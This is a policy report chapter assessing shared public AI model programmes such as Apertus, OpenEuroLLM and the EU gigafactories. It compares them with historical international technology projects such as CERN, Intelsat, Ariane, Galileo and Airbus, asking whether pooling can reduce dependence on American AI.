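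Linåker and colleagues, one of whom works at Hugging Face, chose mostly successful, well-known projects and interviewed only developers. Volunteers might have given a less flattering account of their influence. The researchers were struck by how rarely safety came up. That would be a serious gap in a project building a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### Apertus and its users

Switzerland's Apertus began as a national project and then spread abroad. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Swisscom (2025), a project partner, put the centre's contribution at over 10 million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), including research on specialised models. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that would be worth about $30 million.

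The developers publish the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the weights. About 40% of the data is in languages other than English, including Romansh and Swiss German dialects.

Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss AI company, estimates that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch (quoted in Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on*). Artificialy sells services that use Apertus, so Magnolfi has no obvious reason to understate its performance. In the developers' own tests, the 70-billion-parameter version also scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

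Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, told CSCS (2026) that the aim is trustworthy AI that organisations can build on, and that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

Apertus 1.5, from July 2026, can read images, reason before it answers and handle much longer texts. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested it on 20 questions about the city, such as how to dispose of Teflon pans. In Liip's *Apertus 1.5*, the model's average score was 4.70, up from 4.40 for the original version, on a scale where 6 is best. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheapest models, scored 5.15. Twenty questions allow only a rough comparison. By September, Liip had not used Apertus for any client. Its main complaint was that the model's answers did not stick closely enough to the documents they were supposed to be based on.

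Other organisations use Apertus. The canton of Ticino runs it on its own systems to translate government documents, including sensitive files from its migration office. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament. Ibrahim reports at least 70 deployments outside the project, as well as over four million downloads, though downloads are a poor measure of actual use.

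These users could have downloaded a stronger Chinese model for free, but some had good reasons to choose Apertus. AI Singapore adapted it for South-East Asian languages because its researchers wanted to know exactly what data the model was trained on. Artificialy often prefers it for translating between Switzerland's national languages and for sensitive documents. In these cases, a public programme supplied something that the top-ranked companies did not.

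Most people cannot run a 70-billion-parameter model at home, so a non-profit service, the Public AI Inference Utility, offers Apertus over the internet. In the Taipei Times in October 2025, Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan listed Amazon in Switzerland, Exoscale in Austria, Cudo Compute in Norway, AI Singapore, Australia's national computing facility and CSCS itself as suppliers that might handle a given request. If one withdrew, the others could continue the service with less capacity. The American government could order Amazon to withdraw, but it would find it harder to stop a Swiss public supercomputer that already has its chips.

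Taylor, who held a fellowship in public AI at the time, and Tan present this as the start of an "Airbus for AI", an international laboratory that would train open models for everyone. They suggest that national laboratories and companies could then shift up to 70% of their spending on basic training to adapting and distributing models. So far the partners have pooled only the machines that run Apertus. Switzerland paid for the training, which is the expensive part and the one other countries would most need to share.

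### OpenEuroLLM's first model

OpenEuroLLM is closer to what advocates of pooling have in mind. About 20 universities, companies and computing centres from several European countries started it in February 2025. heise online's *OpenEuroLLM aims to make AI in EU more independent and diverse* gives the budget as €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million came from the EU's Digital Europe programme. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every ten hours in the third quarter of 2026.

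The consortium also gets time on public supercomputers. AI Sweden, one of the partners, reported a grant of 10 million GPU hours in December 2025.

In its first year, OpenEuroLLM mainly trained small models to work out how to mix languages in the training data. It released its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 3 December 2026. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the team trained the model on 1,024 chips of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy, using about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The data covers about 35 languages, but 80% of it is English, mathematics and computer code.

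Prelude is a base model, so it can continue a text but cannot follow instructions or hold a conversation. It also has no safety training, and OpenEuroLLM warns against using it as a chatbot. A ministry that lost access to its American model on the day of the release would therefore have had no immediate use for Prelude. A conversational version should follow within weeks.

The model performs fairly well for its size. Cornelißen (2026), in *Prelude 9B*, found that it outperformed Apertus 8B and other fully open models, as well as Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B, on the consortium's German tests. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B was noticeably better in German but about level across a wider set of languages. Nobody had specifically checked whether the German test questions also appeared in the training data, which would inflate the scores.

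Prelude's design closely follows that of Qwen 3, an earlier Alibaba model, so open research from China saved a European project some work. The team has already started on a 32-billion-parameter model. If it uses as much text as Prelude and Leonardo's chips run at 40% of their peak speed, training will take roughly 4 million GPU hours, well within the grant.

Europe also has several projects doing similar work. CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe* describes a 22-billion-parameter model that a separate group, with members in Lisbon, Edinburgh, Amsterdam and Paris, trained in Barcelona. Germany has OpenGPT-X's Teuken and a newer model, Soofi S. Having several projects gives researchers more chances to try different methods, but it also spreads scarce engineers and computing time over several small models that cover many of the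 same languages.

### Cooperation between supercomputing centres

Advocates also point to the Trillion Parameter Consortium, which has not tried to build a product. It brings together supercomputing centres and laboratories that want to use very large models for science and engineering. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* praises the consortium as a way for members to pool expertise and infrastructure, but names no model that it has trained. The consortium is a good example of scientific cooperation, but because American laboratories are among its members, it is a poor example of independence from the United States.

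In the other collaboration, France's national computing agency, GENCI, and the University of Bristol are studying how centres in different countries can train one model together. In federated learning, each centre keeps its data and trains its own copy of the model on them. The centres regularly exchange the changes to their copies, average them and continue training from the result. A health service could help train a shared model on its patient records without sending them abroad, although the exchanged changes can reveal fragments of the data.

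Communication between centres is the main technical difficulty. Prelude was trained at a single site, but it illustrates the scale of the problem. OpenEuroLLM lists about 8.4 million tokens per training step, so 10 trillion tokens take about 1.2 million steps. Prelude's weights fill 18 gigabytes. If two centres exchanged that much after every step, each would send about 21 million gigabytes during training. Exchanging changes only once every 500 steps would cut this to a manageable 43,000 gigabytes or so, but the centres' copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, and the finished model might be worse.

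The article treats the Franco-British work as proof that worries about sharing data need not prevent cooperation, but it was describing a plan, since it says the partners "will focus" on these techniques. If the method works at large scale, members could combine supercomputers they already own without any one of them having to host everything, though they would still need someone to decide what to train.

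### The EU's gigafactories

The EU's largest AI programme is for computing power. In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, which it hoped would raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for the planned gigafactories. The Blueprint for multinational AI development treated a similar sum as already committed.

The sums became smaller as they became more definite. On 30 July 2026 the Commission opened a tender for up to seven gigafactories. Brookings reports that the EU and national governments would together provide up to €10 billion, and that the Commission hoped private investors would add at least €20 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of this was committed, and that the chips would be American.

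Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the Commission had received no bids for the gigafactories and had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. Companies often bid at the last moment, so the lack of bids may not mean they had lost interest. But the Blueprint projected five working gigafactories by 2027, which leaves the EU about a year to choose the winners, build the sites and install hundreds of thousands of chips. The plan also includes Alice Recoque, a French supercomputer. Advocates expected it in 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gives the date as 2027.

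As part of Portugal's bid, the government offered up to €200 million to buy computing time at a site in Sines, and the EU would match that amount, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). European researchers and companies would get capacity they badly need. But the tender does not make anyone responsible for using that capacity to train a shared model, and if seven countries each win a site, each may want its own model. Brookings criticises member states for competing over where to put the machines and whose national champion should lead.

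Separately, the Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, in November 2025. RAISE is meant to pool computing power, data and funding for scientists. It started as a virtual institute, which coordinates existing laboratories and has none of its own, so it was cheap and quick to set up. At CERN, by contrast, the members jointly own the accelerator and employ the people who run it.

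Europe's Gaia-X shows that a technology project with many members and no operator can leave users dependent on foreign suppliers. Germany and France launched it in 2019 and 2020 to make European users less dependent on American cloud companies. It became an association that writes technical rules and awards labels to cloud services that follow them, but it runs no data centres and sells nothing. American cloud companies joined, and the French provider Scaleway, a founding member, left in 2021. American companies still run most of Europe's cloud services.

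Gaia-X's work had some value, because common rules can help customers move their data between suppliers. But customers also needed a good European service to move to, and nobody was responsible for providing one. A shared AI programme could have the same problem if it produced standards, research papers and spare computing time but had no team responsible for a working model.

### National programmes in Japan, South Korea, France and Canada

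A Japanese public agency has selected Noetra, a venture with money from 44 companies and organisations, to build models for robots, factories and other physical systems. Participants include Sony, Honda and SoftBank. Brookings reports that Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. That is 27 times as many chips as OpenEuroLLM used for Prelude, and much newer ones, but less than 1% of the number in Leicht's plan. Japan would still depend on the United States for the hardware.

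Noetra's companies also have factory data that American developers cannot find on the internet. Rival companies may be reluctant to share it, so Brookings suggests federated learning here too. Noetra has not yet shown results. China is a strong competitor in this field and installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

South Korea makes its developers compete. In 2025 the government chose five groups of companies and universities for its sovereign AI model project, gave them public support, and planned to drop the weakest at regular reviews. Epoch AI's list of notable models includes four Korean models from the first half of 2026. Brookings acknowledges that they do not match the best American and Chinese models, but calls the results striking for the money. This method would be hard to copy in a multinational programme, because the members would have to agree to stop funding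 one country's team.

France and Canada rely more on private companies. Mistral has released models regularly since 2023, though its Mistral Large 4 is well behind the best Chinese open-weight models. The company now also sells computing capacity and hosts other developers' models. Brookings sees this, along with Mistral's reliance on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for money and customers, as a sign of how hard it is for one European company to keep up. In 2024, Canada promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing. Cohere mainly sells models to businesses and governments, which need reliable tools more often than record benchmark scores.

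These companies have a permanent staff and customers who complain when a model doesn't work, both of which BLOOM and Prelude lacked. The Apertus team is trying to get some of this without becoming a company. In September 2026 it agreed with Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, that users of Proton's AI assistant could volunteer feedback to improve Apertus (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026).

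### Money, design or time

The shared models were cheap, and we can estimate how much computing went into each of them. Training a model in which every parameter works on every token takes about six operations per parameter per token:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Prelude has 9.1 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which gives a training compute of 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations. The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). The table compares these runs with those of leading models from about the same time. The figure for GPT-5 is an uncertain estimate by Epoch AI, and the figure for Fable 5 is a guess by Vladimir Nesov.

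| Shared or public model | Training operations | Leading model | Training operations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Google's PaLM, April 2022 | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 |
| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 |
| Prelude 9B, December 2026 | 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 550 |

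Prelude's training run was too small for it to compete with Fable, whatever its developers did. The size of the training run explains much less of the weakness of Apertus, the Swiss model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out four months after Apertus and was much stronger, though it took slightly fewer operations to train. The best open-weight models were then only months behind the frontier, while Magnolfi estimates that Apertus was two years behind.

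Design explains part of the difference. Kimi uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, which gets more out of the same computing power, while Apertus uses all of them. The Swiss team also respects copyright and excludes data from websites whose owners object. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which chose Apertus for its openness, says such restrictions reduce performance. Moonshot can use data it does not disclose, and it may have relied on distillation.

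The rest probably does come down to money, but for people and experiments. A company like Moonshot can test many ideas before the main training run and spend months afterwards teaching the model to write software and use tools, the skills in which Apertus was weakest. Apertus's developers already use a large share of Switzerland's public AI computing, and Ibrahim reports that some people there disagree with this.

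More time alone would not have solved the problem. OpenEuroLLM took 22 months to release a base model, and Alibaba improved its models in the meantime. A project that needs two years to match today's systems will be two years behind when it finishes. More time helps if a team stays together and releases one model after another, as the Swiss plan to do with Apertus 2.0 in 2027, but BigScience's contributors took other jobs after BLOOM.

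The programmes did produce useful things. Students in Zurich and Lausanne worked on a large model, Apertus, an opportunity few universities can offer. SATW's *Compliant by design* counts such training among Apertus's main purposes. Romansh speakers got a model designed with them in mind. Researchers can check what went into Apertus or Prelude, which they cannot do with Kimi or Claude. Ticino has a translation system that no foreign government can switch off.

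If the labour ministry from Section 3 had kept a copy of Apertus, it could have continued translating letters after losing its American model. It would have had more trouble modernising its software, and it should not have trusted Apertus to defend its network. For those two jobs, a free Chinese or American open-weight model would have been a better backup than any shared public model.

None of these programmes had the money or the instructions to try to reach the frontier, so their results do not show that international programmes cannot reach it. The results are evidence against the hope that a modest budget and open participation are enough. The Swiss result also suggests that governments can buy enough computing for a large training run more easily than they can assemble a team that knows how to use it.

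## What earlier international technology programmes did for dependence

Today's shared AI programmes are small and only a few years old, so advocates of pooling also point to older technologies for which Europe once relied on the United States. The Blueprint for multinational AI development cites CERN and Airbus. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests Intelsat, which built the first worldwide satellite communications network. Not all of these programmes reduced their members' dependence, and only the ones that reduced it support the case for joint AI.

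### CERN

After 1945 the largest particle accelerators were in the United States, and so were many of the physicists who had fled Europe. Europeans who wanted to do high-energy experiments usually had to go there.

Americans helped end this dependence. In 1950 Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate in the US delegation to UNESCO, proposed that European countries set up a joint laboratory. Two years later, physicists at Brookhaven, near New York, told visitors from the planned laboratory about a new way of focusing particle beams, and the Europeans redesigned their main machine around it. Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 and paid for it roughly in proportion to their national incomes. The machine started up in November 1959 and was the most powerful in the world until Brookhaven finished its own some months later.

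CERN took much longer to become the leader in particle physics. It made its most famous early discovery, of the W and Z particles, in 1983. Ten years later Congress cancelled a larger American accelerator, and American physicists now go to Geneva to work at the highest energies.

Under its convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results. Americans could read everything CERN discovered, and none of it gave European armies or companies an obvious advantage, so the United States had little reason to obstruct the laboratory. An advanced AI model could threaten both the leading power's profits and its military lead, so CERN's success provides little evidence about what would happen if a joint programme built one.

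National interests also divided CERN's members less than they would divide the members of an AI programme. Krige and Russo (1994), in *Reflections on Europe in Space*, note that governments put their national programmes in high-energy physics second to the European one. In space policy, they kept their own programmes and treated cooperation as optional. AI looks more like space in this respect, since France has Mistral and Germany has several models of its own.

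### Intelsat, a system the United States chose to share

In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in communications satellites and could have built a worldwide system alone. It decided to share one before consulting any partners. Forethought gives three reasons. The US government wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space, it wanted to bring American communications to developing countries first, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

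The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964. Members contributed capital and paid for the service, and in return they got a share of the profits and free access to the technical data. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system and represented the United States.

Votes depended on how much each country was likely to use the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1%, but the more common figure of 61% fits the rules better. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room for them:

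lowest possible US share = 61% × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 50.6%

The United States could therefore never lose its majority. But 14 kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American ones. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days, which prevented the Europeans from blocking a decision indefinitely. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

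Intelsat's other members got a good service but little of the work. By 1971 the United States had provided 52% of Intelsat's capital and received 92% of its spending. But companies elsewhere won a larger share of the contracts with each generation of satellites. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) puts their share at zero for the first, 3% for the second, 6% for the third and 28–37% for the fourth.

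To get a quick deal in 1964, the United States had promised to renegotiate it later. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40% and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979. They also let members set up regional satellite systems, which the United States had opposed, provided these did not seriously harm Intelsat's finances.

Intelsat's members gained a real say in a system that the United States had once dominated, though it took them 15 years. From the 1980s they could also leave for competing systems, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. But voting power in Intelsat did not give members the ability to launch satellites, and any European satellite system needed an American launch until Europe had its own rocket.

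### Symphonie and the American conditions

The US government understood this. The Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a White House memorandum, calls launch services "the one area where the United States can protect its commitments" to Intelsat. The office opposed launching any communications satellite that conflicted with Intelsat's aims. It was even wary of launching one for Canada, because France would then ask for the same treatment.

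This followed existing written policy. *Policy Concerning U.S. Assistance in the Development of Foreign Communications Satellite Capabilities* (Rostow, 1967) allowed officials to withhold items including satellites, rockets, detailed engineering drawings, manufacturing methods and launches from a country that planned to compete with the single global system. It expressly exempted ordinary scientific and technical publications. European engineers were free to read American research, but the US government evidently did not think this would be enough to build a rival.

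France and West Germany tested the policy with Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites that they agreed in 1967 to build together. They split the cost equally and insisted on splitting the contracts equally too, so they repeatedly had to move work between companies. By 1970, according to the CIA, the cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million and the first launch had slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973. The designers had cut one of the satellite's three transmitting antennas to suit the small European rocket that was meant to launch it.

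When the two governments asked in 1968 about an American launch, NASA offered to provide one for a fee if Symphonie remained experimental. A US embassy telegram reports that the head of the French space agency personally thought the answer was good, while a French foreign ministry official found the American definition of "experimental" too narrow. Symphonie's directors took NASA's answer to mean that the United States would not launch a commercial successor.

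The United States then changed its terms in the middle of a negotiation. In October 1970, the State Department hoped that Europe would help pay for the Space Shuttle and related projects, and offered to launch European satellites unless Intelsat's members voted against them. Comsat complained, and Under Secretary Johnson's reply, *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, proposed a stricter rule under which two-thirds of the members would have to vote in favour. Johnson reassured Comsat's president that there was "only the remotest possibility" of a satellite getting that many votes against American opposition. The Europeans learned of the change in February 1971. As with Anthropic's models in June 2026, access depended partly on a discussion between the US government and an American company, in which the foreign customers had no part.

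NASA launched the two Symphonie satellites in December 1974 and August 1975, the first about five years later than planned. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, the launches came with the condition that the satellites could do experimental and humanitarian work but could not earn money.

Symphonie still had some effect on American policy. The CIA reported in December 1970 that Intelsat's members had accepted regional systems in principle, under pressure from Symphonie's backers and several other countries. Symphonie was then late, over budget and not yet launched. The threat of a competing system can improve a supplier's terms well before that system works, though here it helped that the Intelsat agreements were already up for renegotiation.

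### ELDO and Ariane

Europe had been trying to build its own rocket since the early 1960s. Britain had spent about £60 million on Blue Streak, a missile it developed with American help, before cancelling the military project in 1960. It then offered the missile as the first stage of a European satellite launcher. France agreed to build the second stage, Germany the third and Italy a test satellite. In 1964 these countries, with Belgium, the Netherlands and Australia, formally established the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) to run the project.

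ELDO had very little power to run anything. Each government controlled its own stage and chose its own contractors. Krige and Russo cite an eyewitness who said that the stages arrived at the launch site in 1971 from different countries, each with its own engineers and monitoring software. The rocket exploded shortly after take-off. ESA's *Thirty-five years of Ariane* counts 11 launches between 1964 and 1971, seven of which tested only part of the rocket. None put a satellite into orbit, and the budget grew almost fourfold. Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who had helped found CERN, had warned in 1961 that matching stages from different countries would be very difficult.

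In *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)*, Rostow (1966) announced that the United States was ready to help the project, as long as American technology did not end up in competing satellite systems or nuclear missiles. American officials hoped that a civilian rocket under international control would use up money and engineers that France might otherwise put into missiles. A leading power may therefore support a joint programme because it expects the members to do something worse if they work alone.

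After ELDO's last failure, France proposed a new rocket, later named Ariane. It offered to pay the largest share of the cost, asked its partners for 40%, and accepted the financial risk in return for running the project. French engineers chose a fairly simple design and drew on lessons from ELDO and a smaller French rocket. Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, less than six and a half years after the ministers approved it. *Via Satellite* reports that Intelsat, which the American launch policy had protected, had ordered an Ariane launch in 1977. Throughout the 1990s, Ariane's operator sold more than half of the world's commercial satellite launches, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Arianespace and the Ariane Family of Rockets*.

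*The genesis of Ariane 1*, published by the rocket's manufacturer, ArianeGroup, traces the programme to the "draconian non-compete clause" that the United States imposed for launching the Symphonie satellites. André Lebeau, who later headed the French space agency, also thought that France could never have won approval for Ariane if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions.

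American restrictions gave France a good argument for Ariane, but France still had to pay most of the cost and give its partners something else they wanted. Britain would have been happy to keep buying American launches, and Germany was more interested in Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly on the Shuttle. On the eve of the decisive meeting in July 1973, governments had promised only 27% of Ariane's cost. The ministers agreed on a package in which Germany got Spacelab and Britain got a maritime communications satellite.

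Ariane succeeded where ELDO had failed, although it involved many of the same countries and, to some extent, the same engineers. The obvious difference is that one agency was in charge of Ariane. But people had also learned from ELDO's failures, so Ariane might not have gone as smoothly if France had started from nothing.

### Galileo and the return of American rockets

The US armed forces run the Global Positioning System (GPS), and until May 2000 they deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate. European ships, aircraft, banks and mobile networks relied on it anyway. The EU approved its own system, Galileo, in 2002.

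The Pentagon objected strongly to Galileo. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers to warn that Galileo might use the same frequencies as a new American military signal. The United States would then be unable to jam Galileo in a war without jamming its own signal. In June 2004 the two sides agreed that Europe would move its encrypted signal and that their civilian signals would be compatible, so that one receiver could use both systems. The United States accepted Galileo and kept the ability to deny it to an enemy on the battlefield.

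Private companies were supposed to pay much of Galileo's cost, but their consortium collapsed in 2007 and the EU took over the funding. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, almost 15 years after its approval. The launch-tracking site Next Spaceflight puts the cost at €10 billion.

Galileo greatly reduced users' dependence on GPS. Most new phones use both systems, so they can rely on one if the other fails. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most people didn't notice because their devices kept using GPS. Neither system has to be better than the other for this to work, so Galileo is a good precedent for an AI model that governments keep as a backup.

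Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo, but after it voted to leave the EU, the other members would not guarantee its armed forces full access to the encrypted signal, and it withdrew in 2018. A country can lose access to a shared programme it helped fund, although in this case Britain had chosen to leave the EU.

Europe also needed rockets to launch Galileo's satellites, and it ran out of them. It had been using Ariane 5 and Russian Soyuz rockets, but Russia withdrew Soyuz after invading Ukraine in 2022, Ariane 5 made its last flight in 2023, and Ariane 5's successor was years late. Inside GNSS's *Getting Galileo Back to Space* reports that in November 2023 the EU set aside its principle of independent access to space and hired SpaceX. The American company launched four Galileo satellites from Florida in 2024 for about €180 million. DW reports that in December 2025 a European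 rocket carried Galileo satellites for the first time since 2018.

Europe had spent decades building an independent launcher, but it still had to buy American launches for a system meant to reduce its reliance on America. This did little harm, because the gap lasted only about two years and SpaceX was willing to sell the launches. But independence lasts only as long as someone funds the next version of the technology, and the same would be true of AI models.

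### Airbus

In the late 1960s American companies built most of the Western world's airliners. France and Germany agreed in 1969 to develop the A300, a wide-body plane for short and medium routes, and set up Airbus the following year. Britain left the project over its cost, though a British company stayed on to make the wings.

Governments paid most of the A300's development cost through launch aid, which are loans that the company repays from each aircraft sale. If few aircraft sell, taxpayers lose much of the money. The A300 entered service in 1974 and sold so badly that Airbus went more than a year without an order. Airbus lent Eastern Air Lines four planes rent-free for six months in 1977 to win its first big American customer, and Eastern ordered 23 the next year. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after it was founded.

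The United States responded mostly through trade policy. It negotiated limits on launch aid in 1992 and brought a case at the World Trade Organization in 2004. The EU brought its own case about support for Boeing, and the organisation eventually ruled against both sides. After 15 years of litigation, the United States imposed tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods, and the two sides agreed a truce in 2021.

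Airbus gave airlines a second supplier, which brought them better prices and more security, but it never stopped buying American parts. The first A300s had General Electric engines. When the French company Snecma wanted to develop a new engine with General Electric in 1972, the US government refused an export licence because the design used technology from a bomber. Nixon allowed the project in 1973, on the condition that General Electric made the sensitive core in the United States. That engine later powered many of Airbus's best-selling planes.

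These parts still give the United States a veto over some customers. Airbus needs an American licence to sell Iran any aircraft with at least 10% US content by value. Airbus had agreed to sell Iran about 100 planes and had delivered three when the Trump administration cancelled the licences in 2018. A joint AI programme that ran on Nvidia chips might likewise compete successfully with American companies for decades and still need Washington's permission to serve certain countries.

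### Britain's bomb and the 1958 agreement

Britain's nuclear cooperation with the United States is the clearest case of a country losing access to a strategic technology and getting it back. British scientists helped to start the wartime atomic project, and about twenty of them worked at Los Alamos, where the first bombs were built. Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to continue the cooperation after the war. Most members of Congress did not know about the agreement when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The Act made it a crime to share nuclear weapons information with any foreign country.

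Britain decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb alone. It paid for the whole project itself and put William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, in charge of the design. It tested its first bomb in October 1952 and a successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957.

Congress amended the Act in July 1958 to let the government share weapon designs, but only with an ally that had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Only Britain qualified, and it signed a cooperation agreement with the United States the day after the amendment. Britain regained access, 12 years after the United States cut it off, by showing that it could develop atomic weapons without American help.

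As well as the British tests, the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 played a part, because it frightened the United States into pooling scientific effort with its closest ally. France tested a bomb in 1960 but did not get a similar agreement. In 1964 the Johnson administration explicitly barred help for French nuclear weapons and missiles because de Gaulle was pursuing a strategy independent of NATO. Nuclear capability seems to have helped a country that the United States already trusted, and to have made the United States more suspicious of one that it did not trust.

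Renewed access also made Britain more dependent. It adapted American warhead designs and gave up its own Blue Streak missile, partly because it expected to buy an American missile called Skybolt. The United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962 for its own reasons, leaving Britain with no long-range missile. After a dispute, Kennedy agreed to sell Macmillan the submarine-launched Polaris instead. Britain has relied on American missiles for its nuclear force ever since, although it builds its own warheads and submarines.

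This precedent suggests that a middle power could persuade the United States to share better models by building a capable one of its own. The middle power would then have to decide whether to keep funding its own developers when the American models were cheaper and better. Britain's experience with missiles suggests that many governments would stop funding them.

### Comparing the cases

In the table, "time taken" runs from the organisation's founding or the project's approval, except in the nuclear case, where it runs from the cut-off.

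| Programme | What members depended on | What the United States did | Who paid | Time taken | Did dependence fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | American accelerators | Proposed it and shared designs | European governments | 5 years to a leading machine | **Yes**, and it later reversed |
| Intelsat | American communications satellites | Shared its system, then gave up its majority | All members, roughly by use | 9 years to the voting cap, 15 to the end of Comsat's management | **Partly**: more say, but still American rockets |
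| ELDO and Ariane | American launches | Offered ELDO help and restricted commercial satellites | Member states, with France paying most for Ariane | 15 years, including ELDO | **Yes**, until a gap in 2024 |
| Galileo | GPS | Objected, then agreed on compatible signals | The EU | Almost 15 years | **Yes** for users, less so for launches |
| Airbus | American airliners | Restricted an engine, then fought subsidies | Governments and partner companies | 8 years to a big American order, 33 to overtake Boeing | **Yes** for airlines, **partly** for Airbus |
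| Britain's bomb | American weapons research | Ended cooperation, then restored it | Britain alone | 6 years to a bomb, 12 to renewed access | **At first**, then it grew again |

Openness does not explain which of these programmes succeeded. CERN published its results, while Airbus and the British bomb project kept their methods secret. Ariane and Airbus had a clear customer and someone in charge of the whole product. In each case the participants also had to spend public money for years before they had anything useful.

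American opposition was usually limited as well. The United States wanted to protect Intelsat, a military signal or Boeing's sales, and was willing to compromise once it had done so. It tried harder to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but Britain and France could obtain uranium and build reactors without American help. An AI programme would have fewer ways around a determined American refusal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the nuclear-related goods under international export controls have 6 to 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

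### The projects that failed

Most of the programmes in the table are famous because they succeeded. Advocates who choose precedents from this group will overestimate a new programme's odds of success, because the group leaves out lesser-known failures.

Computing offers a less encouraging precedent. In the mid-1960s the United States refused to sell France powerful Control Data computers for its nuclear weapons laboratories. France responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a subsidised programme to create a national computer industry. In 1973 its main company, CII, joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in Unidata, intended as a European rival to IBM. Two years later the French government merged CII with a company controlled by the American firm Honeywell, and Unidata collapsed.

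Unidata had many of the features that advocates of a joint AI programme want: several countries, established companies, public money and a recent American cut-off as motivation. It failed after one member found a better partner. It was also trying to catch up with IBM in a market where customers could not easily move their software to another maker's machines. AI users can switch models more easily, so Unidata's failure does not mean that a joint AI programme would fail in the same way.

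Concorde failed differently, because few customers wanted to pay for it. Britain and France built a supersonic airliner that worked, but only their own national airlines bought it, and 14 entered service. A joint programme could likewise build an impressive AI model that found few customers if its members' own ministries preferred to buy from OpenAI.

Nobody has a complete list of international technology programmes from which to calculate a success rate. Even the successful cases often include an earlier failure, such as ELDO before Ariane, or Galileo's private consortium. A government that joins at the start does not know whether the programme will succeed.

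### A faster-moving target

Ariane's engineers had a fixed goal. Communications satellites had to reach an orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator in 1979, just as they had in 1973. A rocket that could take them there at a reasonable price was useful even if the Americans had a better one.

Satellite technology advanced faster. Symphonie could carry two television channels, while the fourth generation of Intelsat satellites, which began flying almost four years earlier, could carry 12. AI is changing faster still. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year for as long as Ariane took from approval to first flight, it would grow about 2,000-fold, and a programme that had fixed its budget and design at the start would finish with a model that was far out of date.

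Some parts of an AI programme could take much less time than building a rocket or an accelerator. Chatham House points out that chips and servers are modular, so a laboratory can add them in stages, whereas CERN's largest machine took over 10,000 scientists and engineers about a decade to design and build. Developers can also download other people's models and build on them.

But construction was often only part of the delay. Krige and Russo estimate that European governments took eight years to settle whether to have a launcher. Faster chips do not shorten such negotiations. Eight years before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, a model whose writing often became incoherent within a page.

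## Who would govern a shared programme and who would get its models

Anyone with access to a finished model's weights can copy them, a problem that Europe's rocket and aircraft builders did not face. The founders of a joint AI programme would therefore have to agree on who keeps the weights, as well as who pays for them and who votes.

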